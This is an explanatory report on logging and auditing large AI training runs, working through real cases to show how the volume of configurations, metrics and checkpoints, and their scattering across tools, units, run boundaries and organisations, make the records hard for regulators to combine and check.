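# Logging and auditing AI training runs: the problem of volume and fragmentation for regulators

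## What a training run records

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, software uses data to adjust these weights until the model performs well. One continuous training job is called a training run. During a run, the computers save a large volume of records: the settings people chose, how wrong the model's predictions were at each step, which machines failed and when, and periodic full copies of the model. Developers (the organisations that train models) keep these records for their own purposes, mostly to find faults and compare attempts. A regulator could use the same records to learn how a developer made a model, which testing the finished model reveals only indirectly.

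Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, are the best example because a few groups train them in public. They predict text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word.

### From small trials to a finished model

Developers usually train small models before a large one. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained trial models with between 40 million and 16 billion weights and extrapolated from them to decide how large its flagship model should be. The flagship has 405 billion weights. In *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*, Held (2026) describes just over 1,000 small experiments that Marin, an open lab at the non-profit Open Athena, ran to decide how often a large model should see each kind of text.

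The stages that produce the model itself come after the trials. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the time each stage took for a model with 32 billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI. The GPUs in the table are the chips that do the arithmetic.

| Stage | What happens | Olmo 3, 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text | 5.5 trillion tokens; about 9.5 days on 512 GPUs, then 35 days on 1,024 |
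| Mid-training | The same task on a smaller, better selection, with more mathematics and code | Two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens each; about 1.5 days |
| Long-context extension | The same task on long documents | One run; about a day |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The model learns to imitate example answers | Four runs with different settings, 36 hours in parallel, then about 12 hours of comparison |
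| Preference tuning | The model learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other | About 18 hours for a set of runs, stretched over several days by an unstable cluster |
| Reinforcement learning | The model attempts tasks, and software reinforces whatever led to high-scoring answers | About 5 days, at least one of them lost to faults; later another 21 days for an improved version |

That makes eight training runs before preference tuning if the move from 512 to 1,024 GPUs partway through pre-training counts as a continuation of the same run, and nine if it counts as a new one. Where a run begins and ends is partly a convention. The team also averaged the weights of the two mid-training runs, so neither run directly produced the model that went on to the next stage. A model's lineage is the chain of runs, data sets and earlier models behind it, and here that chain forks and rejoins.

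### What each stage leaves behind

The kinds of record are much the same at every stage, even where the software differs. The first is a configuration file, which exists before the run starts. Here is an invented one for a pre-training run:

```
run_name:            demo-pretrain-03
code_version:        4f9c2e1
start_from:          none
architecture:        transformer, 32 layers, width 4096
data_mix:            web-and-code-v2
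data_seed:           1234
tokens_per_step:     2,000,000
total_steps:         500,000
peak_learning_rate:  0.0003
save_every:          1,000 steps
```

The run name is a label for people. The code version identifies the exact state of the training program, since an update can change the result. `start_from: none` means training begins from random weights. In a fine-tuning run, this line would name an earlier saved model, so anyone tracing a model's lineage would look here first. The architecture is the network's design, including the kinds, number and size of its layers and how they connect. Here it is 32 layers of a common type, each working with lists of 4,096 numbers. `data_mix` identifies the prepared text, and `data_seed` is the starting number for the shuffle that determines the text's order. The software adjusts the weights once per step, after processing 2 million tokens, and takes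 500,000 steps, for a total of one trillion tokens. The learning rate controls the size of each adjustment and typically climbs to a peak early in the run, then declines. The last line makes the software save a copy of the model every 1,000 steps.

Hyperparameters are settings that people or software choose, such as the learning rate and the number of tokens per step, unlike weights, which the model learns from data. Real configurations are longer, and some of their lines make sense only alongside other runs. For example, *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) gives the learning rate of Marin's largest model as the output of a fitted formula, whose inputs are the number of training tokens, the width of the network and the tokens per step. Understanding why the model has that learning rate therefore requires the logs of earlier experiments.

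The seed makes a run repeatable. According to training slides from Argonne National Laboratory (2026), the same seed, data files and mixing weights produce the same batch of text every time. But two runs can share a seed and differ in everything else, and the documentation of *rig training logs*, a public collection covering 342 pre-training runs, warns that a seed does not identify a run on its own.

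During the run, the software records metric series, each of which is one quantity measured repeatedly. The most important is the loss, a score for how badly the model predicts the next token. Developers usually send these series to an experiment tracker, a program that stores the settings and measurements of many runs so that people can compare them. Xu's *Qwen 3 speedruns (QK Norm, Muon)* shows the simplest use, a single chart on the tracker Weights & Biases that overlays the loss curves of four small models.

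Such a chart can hide a sudden spike, because many web-based trackers display only a sample of the measurements, according to *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023). The Falcon team built its own viewers for that reason. Spikes are often the first sign of trouble. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) defines a loss spike as a sudden rise in a loss that had been falling normally, with no recovery over a certain period, and lists it among the reasons for restarting a job, along with errors and jobs that hang.

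Restarting a run requires a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and usually of the state of the optimiser, the part of the software that works out each adjustment to the weights. *LLM360 K2* (2025), which describes an open model trained on 480 GPUs, reports hardware trouble almost every week. Each time, the team replaced the broken machine and restarted from the latest checkpoint. Checkpoints also let outsiders study how a model developed. *SwaFlow* (2026), a fully open suite of language models, includes 386 checkpoints from which anyone can resume training, plus the data order and the configuration of every run in the paper. The team saved more checkpoints during training than it released.

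A step number alone does not identify a checkpoint. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists the Olmo 3 checkpoints used in the study. The step count restarts at each stage of base training, so there are three different checkpoints at step 8,000.

The last kind of record is the notes that engineers write for each other. Marin's are public and often blunt. On Marin's page about a series of loss spikes, an engineer admits that the team had been "too proud, too foolish" to adopt a known remedy sooner. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* links many of its trial experiments to a discussion thread and a tracker page, and ends some of them with a one-line verdict. Notes like these record why somebody changed something, which no metric series does.

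### How runs depart from their configuration

A regulator who asked only for the configuration file would often get a poor description of the run. Meta's OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, is an example. The team released its logbook with the models, and *OPT* (Zhang, Roller et al., 2022) reports that the run used 992 GPUs. Over two months, hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts and took more than 100 machines out of service. The team had no count of automatic restarts, but estimated more than 70 from the difference between the number of machines replaced and the number of manual restarts.

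The engineers also changed the settings during the run. When the loss shot up, they went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate. They tightened the limit on the size of the gradients (the raw signal used to adjust the model) from 1.0 to 0.3, tried a different optimiser but abandoned it, and switched to a newer version of a core software library. By the end, the learning rate and code version no longer matched the original plan.

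Two years later, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reported that pre-training of Meta's largest Llama 3 model stopped 466 times in 54 days. Of these stops, 47 were planned, some to update the configuration or the data, and 419 were unexpected. Meta traced about 78% of the unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. People had to intervene significantly only three times, because software handled the rest. That is good engineering, but it probably also means that engineers wrote no notes on most of the unexpected stops.

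Marin's retrospective on its model with 32 billion weights is the best source for a run that outsiders can follow almost step by step. At step 18,500, the team cut the number of text sequences per step from 8,192 to 7,680 because it had lost one of its four groups of chips and needed a number divisible by three. It raised the number again at step 21,010. Loss spikes led the engineers to tighten the gradient limit at about step 56,400 and to add a further filter at about step 72,200. They then accidentally switched that filter off for a few thousand steps, which may have made the instability worse. At step 80,000 they changed the architecture by adding a normalisation step inside each layer and carried over the old weights, after which the spikes stopped.

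The finished Marin model was trained on about 6.4 trillion tokens, not counting several short rescue attempts and an entire final phase that the team ran and then abandoned. The abandoned phase had two faults, both involving record-keeping as much as engineering. First, test questions from a mathematics benchmark had got into the training data. The team had corrected its preparation script to remove them, but the cluster still held a copy of the data made before the correction. Second, near step 190,000 the training loss shifted to a new level and stayed there, while the loss on separate test text did not change. The engineers concluded that their lightweight shuffling method had produced long stretches of similar text. Without a record of the data order, the shift would have looked like a fault in the model.

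Smoother runs also change partway through. Marin's latest model, which has 535 billion weights and uses 23 billion of them for any one token, finished pre-training on 5 November 2026. Anyone could follow the run on a tracker page, a discussion thread and a live dashboard. About two weeks in, Hall (2026) pointed readers to all three in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* and said the run was going "almost boringly well". Dial's chart of the full run plots the loss at every logged step and marks five major changes with dashed lines, including two revisions of the data mix.

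### Logs, reports and audits

People use "log" loosely for all of this. Strictly, a log is a record that software writes automatically as events happen. A report is an account that somebody writes for a reader, choosing what to include. An audit is a check by an independent party against a standard. OPT's logbook falls between a log and a report because engineers wrote it by hand.

Reports contain mistakes that logs do not. Marin warns that it wrote its retrospective on an earlier model after the run and that minor inaccuracies may remain. The Llama 3 paper has a small error in its table of what caused 419 unexpected interruptions. It attributes 148 of them, or 30.1%, to faulty GPUs, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%. The counts in the table add up to 419, so the percentage is probably wrong, and the paper repeats the error when it attributes 58.7% of unexpected interruptions to GPU problems of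 all kinds (the counts give 64%). Readers can find this error from the table alone, but they would need Meta's logs to check whether 148 is right.

Publishing the logs is not an audit either. When the spikes appeared in Marin's 32-billion-weight run, outside experts were looking at the same public curves as the team. Some told the engineers that the run was doomed, some hedged, and others thought the spikes were acceptable. They had complete access but no agreed standard for judging what they saw. For the 535-billion-weight model, Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) points to a public prediction of the score the model would reach on a standard benchmark. This gives outsiders a definite standard for judging the result, but the developer chose it.

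These examples also come from unusually open developers. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) observes that teams have rarely released complete logbooks. Developers who release a model's weights commonly publish the final checkpoint without the data and intermediate steps behind it.

Even a fully open model's records are scattered. Marin keeps the code for its 32-billion-weight model in two repositories, the retrospective on a documentation site and the metric series on Weights & Biases. For a newer model, *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) directs anyone who wants to reproduce the work to GitHub and Discord, a chat service. The Olmo 3 team used one program for pre-training and another for reinforcement learning.

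Regulators face two problems with these records. The first is volume, because training produces far more of them than any staff could read. The second is fragmentation, because they are kept in different places and use different formats and vocabularies, which makes them hard to combine or compare.

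## How much is recorded

The size of a developer's training records depends on the number of runs, the number of steps in each run, the number of quantities measured at each step, and the size and frequency of checkpoints. Measurements and checkpoints need separate estimates, because a measurement is a single number while a checkpoint of a large model takes up trillions of bytes.

### One large run

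A hypothetical run trains a model with one trillion weights for 500,000 steps. The software records 20,000 metrics at every step. Each value takes 16 bytes, 8 for the measurement and 8 for the step number. The team keeps a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, at 14 bytes per weight.

```
Measurements
  20,000 series x 500,000 steps   = 10 billion values
  10 billion values x 16 bytes    = 160 GB

Checkpoints
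  1 trillion weights x 14 bytes   = 14 TB each
  14 TB x 500 checkpoints         = 7,000 TB = 7 PB
```

A terabyte (TB) is 1,000 gigabytes (GB), and a petabyte (PB) is 1,000 terabytes. The measurements would fit on a laptop, but the checkpoints would fill 350 hard drives of 20 TB each.

The run's other records fall between these two sizes or well below them. According to Lockwood's *storage for LLM training*, the training text of a leading model takes up dozens of terabytes once converted into tokens. Configuration files are much smaller. *Logging at scale and performance*, the guidance for users of the tracker Weights & Biases, recommends keeping each one under 10 MB.

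### How the example compares with real runs

The number of steps in a training run is roughly the number of training tokens divided by the number of tokens per step. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*, a guide to how the company trained its open model SmolLM3, lists both figures for several models.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Tokens per step | Steps (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
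| DeepSeek LLM 67B | 67 billion | 2 trillion | 18.9 million | 106,000 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 67 million | 231,000 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 7 billion | 5 trillion | 4.2 million | 1.2 million |
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 11 trillion | 2.3 million | 4.8 million |

The smallest model took the most steps because it trained on less data per step. So a regulator can't assume that a bigger model has longer metric series. The invented model takes 500,000 steps, and Kimi K2, which is the same size, took fewer than half that many.

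*From Research to Production* (2025), by the tracker company Neptune, describes customers who follow "thousands, even tens of thousands" of metrics over several months. The numbers get this high because teams measure the same quantities in each layer of the network. W&B's guidance includes an example with 20,000 metrics logged five times a minute, or 100,000 values a minute, which is the most that W&B recommends. At that rate the invented run would last 69 days. This is close to the 54 days that Meta reported on for Llama 3, so the example is at least plausible.

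Real totals could be much lower or higher. W&B's *Best Practices for Logging data for Foundational Model Builders* says that many teams log their less important metrics only every 100 steps. If the invented run did this for 19,000 of its 20,000 series, its 160 GB would shrink to less than 10 GB. At the high end, Neptune's *Learnings From Teams Training Large-Scale Models* (2025) mentions loads of up to a million data points per second, which would produce the invented run's 10 billion values in under three hours. Neptune sells software for such loads and names no run that reached this rate, so the figure is best read as a peak.

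Checkpoint sizes are better documented. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs performance benchmarks, uses a 15 TB checkpoint to represent a model with one trillion weights, of which the optimiser's state takes up 13.2 TB. Slides from OpenSFS (2026), a group that supports an open file system, give 18 TB for the same case. By MLCommons's figures, deleting the optimiser's state would leave 1.8 TB per checkpoint and reduce the invented run's 7 PB to 0.9 PB. The smaller checkpoints would still be enough to test the model as it was when each was saved, but not to resume training exactly.

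Theory and practice differ most on how often to save checkpoints. MLCommons reasons that a team should save about 20 checkpoints between expected failures. Failures become more common as clusters grow, so this rule implies 155 checkpoints a day on 16,000 chips and 967 a day on 100,000 chips, the latter writing more than 14 PB a day. *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training* (Lockwood, 2025) examined more than 85,000 checkpoints from 40 actual runs, each on more than 1,024 GPUs. Lockwood works for VAST Data, which runs storage for many large training clusters. In one run, training a model that Lockwood estimates at 800 billion weights, a checkpoint reached shared storage every 40 minutes, or 36 times a day. Teams probably save more often to drives inside the training machines and copy only some of those checkpoints to shared storage.

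Lockwood's sample averages about 2,100 checkpoints per run, four times as many as in the invented run. This counts checkpoints written, but teams can delete old ones during a run, so a regulator who arrives afterward will find only what the developer chose to keep. The 14 bytes per weight is also an assumption. Lockwood used it to calculate each model's size from the size of its checkpoints, and puts the resulting uncertainty at about 15%.

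### The runs behind a released model

Most of a developer's runs never produce a model that anyone outside will use. Hugging Face ran more than 100 ablations, trial runs that each change one thing to measure its effect, for SmolLM3, a model with only 3 billion weights. Marin needed just over 1,000 small experiments for a single question about its data. The largest developers publish less. In December 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy Neptune, and OpenAI (2025) said the two companies had developed tools for its researchers to "compare thousands of runs", which gives an order of magnitude but no total.

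Spending gives a better idea of the proportions. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated what share of three companies' research computing went into final training runs. They define a final run as all the training that directly produced a released model, from pre-training to the last adjustments, so one "final run" can include several runs in the sense used here.

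| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, come from documents they filed before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu then took the models each company released during a period starting one quarter later, to allow for the delay between training and release, and estimated the cost of training each one:

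```
cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second x utilisation x 3,600) x price per GPU-hour
```

FLOP is the number of arithmetic operations in training. Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's top speed that training achieves in practice. For example, a model that took 10^24 operations on chips with a peak of 9.89 x 10^14 operations per second, at 25% utilisation, needed about 1.1 million GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, that is about $2.2 million. Since outsiders don't know the utilisation or price, Denain and Wu drew both at random from plausible ranges 50,000 times and looked at the spread of the results.

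MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. The OpenAI figure is less reliable because its total comes from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed to investors before the end of 2024. Epoch AI, the research group that published both estimates, also had to guess that OpenAI was spreading its research computing costs over two years. For GPT-4.5, the largest model in the estimate, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low ends multiply to about $130 million and the high ends to about $1.2 billion. Even the higher figure is less than a quarter of $5 billion, so the finding that final runs are a minority seems to hold for that year. It may not hold now. OpenAI has committed to about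 $50 billion of computing for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, and nobody has published a comparable breakdown.

The remaining 77% to 90% of the spending likely overstates how much computation went to other training runs. Some of the money paid for generating synthetic data, which is not training. Experiments also tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the arithmetic than of the spending. SmolLM3's main run used more GPU-hours than its ablations and debugging did, at 276,480 (63% of the total) compared with 161,280, but it made up less than 1% of the project's runs.

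The number of runs matters most to a regulator deciding how much to ask for. Suppose the developer of the invented model also did 5,000 trial runs on billion-weight models, logged 1,000 series in each run over 20,000 steps (the length in Hugging Face's standard trial configuration), and kept one checkpoint per run.

| | Final run | 5,000 trial runs |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration files | 1 | 5,000 |
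| Metric series | 20,000 | 5 million |
| Measurements | 160 GB | 1.6 TB |
| Checkpoints | 7 PB | 0.07 PB |

A rule that covered only final runs would miss everything in the right-hand column, including the trials that explain why the developer chose its settings. It would also miss any large model that the developer trained but never released. A rule that covered every run would add only about 1% to the bytes, because checkpoints of small models are small. But it would multiply the number of metric series by about 250 and the number of configuration files by 5,000.

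### Runs that AI agents launch

Until recently, the number of trial runs depended partly on how many experiments people had time to design, start and check. AI agents are removing that limit. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left a coding agent to improve the training of a small language model. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days, about one every four minutes, and found 20 improvements. A log of the project would consist almost entirely of experiments that led to no improvement.

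In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). By then, agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday. OpenAI notes that its computing capacity also grew a great deal over the period, so agents may explain only part of the increase in experiments.

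*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) looked more closely at how agents experiment, using eight research tasks in areas such as fine-tuning and selecting pre-training data. The AI model under test designed the experiments, while a second agent wrote the code, ran it on a single GPU, sent the measurements to an experiment tracker and wrote a report. Each attempt had 40 hours of GPU time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used this time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

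The low price of automated research could increase the number of runs, even though a better researcher needs fewer of them to reach the same result. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including GPU time, while an attempt by a human expert cost $9,123, including salary. A developer could therefore pay for about 32 automated attempts with the money for one human attempt. Developers seem more likely to spend the savings on further experiments than to leave their chips idle.

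The number of runs can also rise without extra computing. When Jaffe and Sherburn let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, write and run its own code instead of passing instructions to a second agent, it carried out roughly three times as many training runs within the same GPU budget. Its results were about the same, and it scored its work about half as often. A regulator tracking only total computing would not have noticed the difference. Counting experiments would also have been unreliable, because Claude Fable 5.1 often put several training runs into one experiment, while the human experts typically changed one thing at a time.

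### Storage, transfer and attention

Measurements are easy to store. Those from the invented final run and all 5,000 trials come to less than 2 TB, which fits on one drive. Checkpoints need a data centre, but some public bodies have one. ALCF's *Aurora's DAOS and Lustre excel in MLPerf Storage Benchmark for large-scale AI* reports that the Aurora supercomputer at Argonne, a US government laboratory, wrote nearly 1 TB per second using an eighth of the servers in one of its storage systems. At that speed, writing 7 PB would take about two hours.

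Checkpoints take much longer than measurements to move between organisations. Over a dedicated line carrying 10 gigabits per second, the 160 GB of measurements would arrive in about two minutes and the 7 PB of checkpoints in 65 days. But a regulator rarely needs all the checkpoints. Developers usually store them outside the tracker and record only their locations in it, as Neptune recommends. Inspectors could use the same records to find a single checkpoint when they needed one for verification, and copy it in about three hours.

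The tightest limit is how much people can look at, and faster equipment does little to ease it. At one second per chart, a person would need more than five hours to glance at every series from the final run, and about 1,400 hours for the trials. The charts can also hide spikes, because W&B displays at most 1,000 points per line, or one in 500 for a series of 500,000 steps. The selection of points changes each time the page reloads, so two inspectors looking at the same chart could see different spikes. W&B also warns that too many distinct metrics slow its software more often than too many steps do, and a rule covering every run would multiply those metrics. Neptune said in 2025 that its own product had solved the problem of taking the data in, and that the next challenge was "making this data useful at scale".

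## Why the records do not fit together

Software can work through far more charts than people can if the records use the same formats and words, but training records rarely do. The mismatches have four sources, and a common file format alone would fix only one of them.

| Source of the mismatch | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | One program holds the loss, another the machine failures | A common file format |
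| Meaning | "Batch size" can be 16, 1,024 or 4,194,304 for the same run | Agreed definitions and units |
| Boundaries | A restarted job can appear as one run or two | Agreed rules on what counts as a run |
| Organisations | The cloud company has the machine logs, the developer has the settings | Shared identifiers and a right to ask |

### Tools

Suppose the loss jumps at step 120,000 and an inspector wants to know why. The experiment tracker records the loss by step number, while the cluster's log records machine failures by clock time. The code repository records changes by version, and the data-loading program records its place as a position in a list of files. To find out whether a machine failure caused the jump, the inspector has to work out when step 120,000 ran and compare that time with the cluster's log, which is reliable only if the systems' clocks agree.

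According to *From Data to Decision* (2025), W&B, MLflow and similar trackers log settings and scores but offer little for data sets that change over time. Other programs track those changes, but researchers have to connect the two kinds of program themselves. *SetGo* (2026) notes that MLflow stores settings and output files but not a data set's lineage.

Records can also fail to show which version of the code a run used. For *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers repeated the later training stages of a small OLMo 2 model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Ai2 had published its commands and data but not the exact code versions. The researchers looked up the last versions from before Ai2's runs and found that the scripts differed from their own in only two minor ways. They could do this because the code's history was public, whereas a regulator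 examining a closed developer would have to ask for it.

Even trackers that do the same job store the results differently. Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore (2025) write in *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* that the vast majority of machine-learning frameworks record a model's history in proprietary formats, which makes records hard to combine. Neptune's *Migrate from Weights & Biases* matches one W&B logging command to several Neptune commands, depending on whether the user is logging a number, a file or a series of files. These differences between trackers can be fixed. Trackio, a newer tracker, copies W&B's commands, so most users can switch by changing one line of code, according to Hugging Face's *Migrating to Trackio*.

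Old records are harder to move than new ones, as Neptune's customers discovered after OpenAI agreed to buy the company. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buys Polish Startup Neptune to Improve AI Modeling* (2025) reported that OpenAI planned to keep the tools for its own use and wind down outside access. Neptune (2025) gave users of its hosted service three months, until 5 March 2026, to export their records. It would then irreversibly delete whatever remained, and none of it would go to OpenAI. Customers who ran Neptune on their own machines made separate arrangements. Neptune warned that exports "can take days to weeks", and its *Migration overview* ruled out extending the deadline or recovering deleted records.

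Customers who exported in time could still lose detail when they loaded the files into another tracker. *Neptune Exporter*, recoord's copy of the export program on the code-sharing site GitHub, documents what happens at each destination. For example, Neptune let a run branch off from an earlier run and kept the link between them, which many other trackers can't do.

| Destination | What changes |
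|---|---|
| MLflow | Step numbers must be whole; a branch's link to its parent survives as a text tag at best |
| W&B | Step numbers must be whole; support for branches is limited |
| Comet | No support for links between branches |
| Pluto | By default, only one in every 50 steps survives |
| ZenML | Each metric series shrinks to its minimum, maximum, final value and count; text logs disappear |

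If the invented run with 20,000 series of 500,000 values had moved to ZenML, 80,000 of its 10 billion numbers would remain. A loss spike in the middle of the run might survive as a maximum, with no record of when it happened. The exported files keep the full series, but a developer who deleted them after loading them into a new tracker may have lost a lot of data.

A rule on keeping records therefore has to bind the developer even when a vendor holds the files, and it has to specify how detailed the records must be. The vendor's size is not much protection against a shutdown. Neptune's service closed because a larger company was buying it, though Weights & Biases' *How to migrate from Neptune ai to Weights and Biases Experiment Tracking* presents W&B's place within CoreWeave, a large cloud company, as a safeguard.

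### Meaning

The batch size is the amount of data in one training step. Developers record it in several ways, and all of the following describe the same setting:

```
1,024 sequences x 4,096 tokens in each        = 4,194,304 tokens
64 devices x 16 sequences on each             = 1,024 sequences
64 devices x 4 sequences x 4 rounds           = 1,024 sequences
```

A sequence is one stretch of text. The last line applies when a device doesn't have enough memory for 16 sequences at once. The device then processes four at a time and adds up the results of four rounds before the software adjusts the weights. So a configuration file could give the batch size as 4,194,304; 1,024; 16; or 4, and each number would be correct for the program that reads it.

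An inspector who finds only the number 16 can't work out the total batch size without knowing how many devices took part, how many rounds they did, and whether each device held a full copy of the model. If each copy is so large that four devices have to share it, 64 devices hold only 16 copies. At 16 sequences per copy, the batch would then be 256 sequences instead of 1,024.

Sequence length matters just as much. Ettinger and colleagues doubled it from 4,096 tokens in OLMo 2 to 8,192 in Olmo 3, so 1,024 sequences now contain about 8.4 million tokens. An inspector comparing the two model families by number of sequences would miss the change.

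Outsiders sometimes have to guess at missing figures. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimated how much computation Meta spent on fine-tuning its largest Llama 3 model. They had the pre-training batch size, 16 million tokens, but needed the fine-tuning batch size in examples. They assumed 1,000 tokens per example, which gave 16,000 examples per step, and estimated that fine-tuning took about 1% as much computation as pre-training. The estimate is proportional to the assumed batch size, so 160 examples per step would have given 0.01%. Their conclusion that fine-tuning used little computation holds either way, but a regulator could not rely on the number. Parameter counts cause similar problems in compute estimates.

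Learning rates are hard to compare without batch sizes, even though they are plain numbers without a unit. The Olmo 3 model with 32 billion weights had a peak learning rate of 0.0006, twice that of the model with 7 billion weights. Developers usually give larger models lower rates, and Ettinger and colleagues call the difference unintuitive. They say it is partly compensated for by the larger model's batch size, which was 8 million tokens per step instead of 4 million. A bigger batch gives a less noisy estimate of how the weights should change, so the software can safely adjust them more. An inspector who saw only the two learning rates might conclude that Ai2 had set the larger model's rate too high.

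The optimiser can make an even greater difference. Suppose the gradient for one weight is steady at 0.001 and the learning rate is 0.0003. Plain gradient descent, the simplest optimiser, multiplies the two and moves the weight by 0.0000003. Adam, a common optimiser for language models, first divides the gradient by its typical recent size, which here gives about 1. It therefore moves the weight by about 0.0003, a thousand times as far, so a learning rate that is ordinary for Adam would be low for plain gradient descent.

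Loss values are also hard to compare between models, because developers usually average loss over tokens and different models split text into tokens differently. For example, suppose two models are tested on the same 4,000 bytes of text. One splits it into 1,000 tokens and has an average loss of 2.0, while the other splits it into 800 tokens and has an average loss of 2.4. The second model predicted the text better despite its higher average, because its total loss is 1,920 and the first model's is 2,000. Dividing total loss by bytes instead of tokens removes the problem, and Ettinger and colleagues do this when they test small models.

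The opposite problem also occurs, when one thing has many names. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found 947 different section names in public model documentation, including 38 for sections about training. These documents are summaries for users, so raw logs could be more or less consistent. Moving records between trackers can also make different names identical. The Neptune export program replaces characters that W&B doesn't allow with underscores, so `train/loss` and `train.loss` would both become `train_loss`.

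When developers use different names for the same thing, a translation list solves the problem, and a language model could probably draft most of the list. It is harder to catch one name being used for several things, because nothing looks wrong. A common file format would preserve `batch_size: 16` from one system to another, but the inspector still would not know what the 16 counts. To prevent this, developers would have to agree on a definition, including a unit, before they fill in the field.

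### Boundaries

Whether a restart creates a new run depends on the software. Ultralytics' *Experiment Tracking with Neptune*, a guide for people training image-recognition models, says that resuming an interrupted job created a new run in the tracker. If Meta had used such software for Llama 3, the 466 stops in 54 days could have split one pre-training run into up to 467 runs in the tracker.

A new training stage can continue the previous one in some respects and start afresh in others. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes repeating the mid-training of an OLMo 2 model. The researchers loaded the weights and the optimiser's state from step 1,907,359 of pre-training, but reset the step counter and the position in the data to zero, following Ai2's own settings. The job needed several launches, and from the third on they turned off one type of temporary checkpoint,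 so the options changed within what they treated as a single run.

Released models have longer histories. The lineage of Olmo 3.1 Think, Ai2's reasoning model with 32 billion weights, includes at least eight earlier models:

```
1. Pre-trained model         5.5 trillion tokens
2. Mid-trained model A       from 1, 100 billion tokens
3. Mid-trained model B       from 1, 100 billion tokens
4. Merged model              from 2 and 3, no training
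5. Long-context model        from 4, 100 billion tokens
6. Fine-tuned model          from 5
7. Preference-tuned model    from 6
8. Olmo 3 Think              from 7, by reinforcement learning
   Olmo 3.1 Think            from 8, by 21 more days of it
```

The number of training runs in this path depends on what a regulator counts. Counting only the work since the previous release gives one run, the last 21 days on 224 GPUs. Counting every job that changed the weights gives eight, or seven if the last 21 days are part of the run that produced Olmo 3 Think, as Ai2 describes them. More than one of the four fine-tuning runs belongs in the lineage if the team merged several of them. If the team kept only one, a regulator has to decide whether the three discarded runs count. The merged model is also an ancestor, but it has no loss curve because it has no training run of its own.

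The choice of counting rule can nearly double the total. Erben and colleagues recommend counting the shared training of merged models once, then adding what is unique to each. For this lineage, that gives 5.8 trillion tokens up to the long-context model, made up of 5.5 trillion of pre-training and three stages of 100 billion each. Adding up the full histories of both mid-trained models would give 11.3 trillion for the same training. The first total seems clearly better, but a spreadsheet that summed the histories of a model's parents would produce the second.

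Merging has since become more elaborate. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes a model whose developers alternated between training and merging, both from one stage to the next and within branches that specialised in different skills. For each merge, they took the differences between several models and a reference checkpoint, weighted them and added the result to the reference. To make such a merge reproducible, the record needs the weighting, the reference checkpoint and the scaling method as well as a list of the parent models.

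Distillation, in which a new model (the student) learns from the outputs of an existing one (the teacher), leaves even less of a record. The student may start from random weights, so its configuration file would contain `start_from: none` even if most of its abilities came from the teacher. Erben and colleagues would count the teacher's work when it scores the student's possible answers during training, but not when it writes a reusable data set in advance, so two students of the same teacher could have different official histories. They admit that excluding the data set work fits poorly with the EU AI Act, whose introductory text lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

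When a developer keeps updating a model that people already use, which is called continual training, the run also has no clear end. Erben and colleagues expect this to make the idea of a separate "training run" increasingly ambiguous. A file format can include a field for a model's parents, but someone still has to define what counts as a parent.

### Organisations

Few developers could hand over a model's whole history even if they wanted to. Tülu 3 405B is a good example because its developer, Ai2, is unusually open. Ai2 started with a Llama model that Meta had pre-trained. For preference tuning, as Erben and colleagues describe it, the team collected answers from outside models and its own, then had another capable model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, grade them. Ai2 can document everything it did, but the pre-training logs belong to Meta, and only OpenAI knows how it trained GPT-4o.

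The amount of computing an organisation did to train a model is a poor guide to the importance of the history it holds. Erben and colleagues estimate that preference tuning took about 5 x 10^20 operations, compared with 4 x 10^25 for the original model, or roughly one part in 80,000. It still raised the average score on a set of tests from 58.2 to 61.2. A regulator who wanted to know why the model prefers certain answers would start at Ai2, even though Meta did most of the computing.

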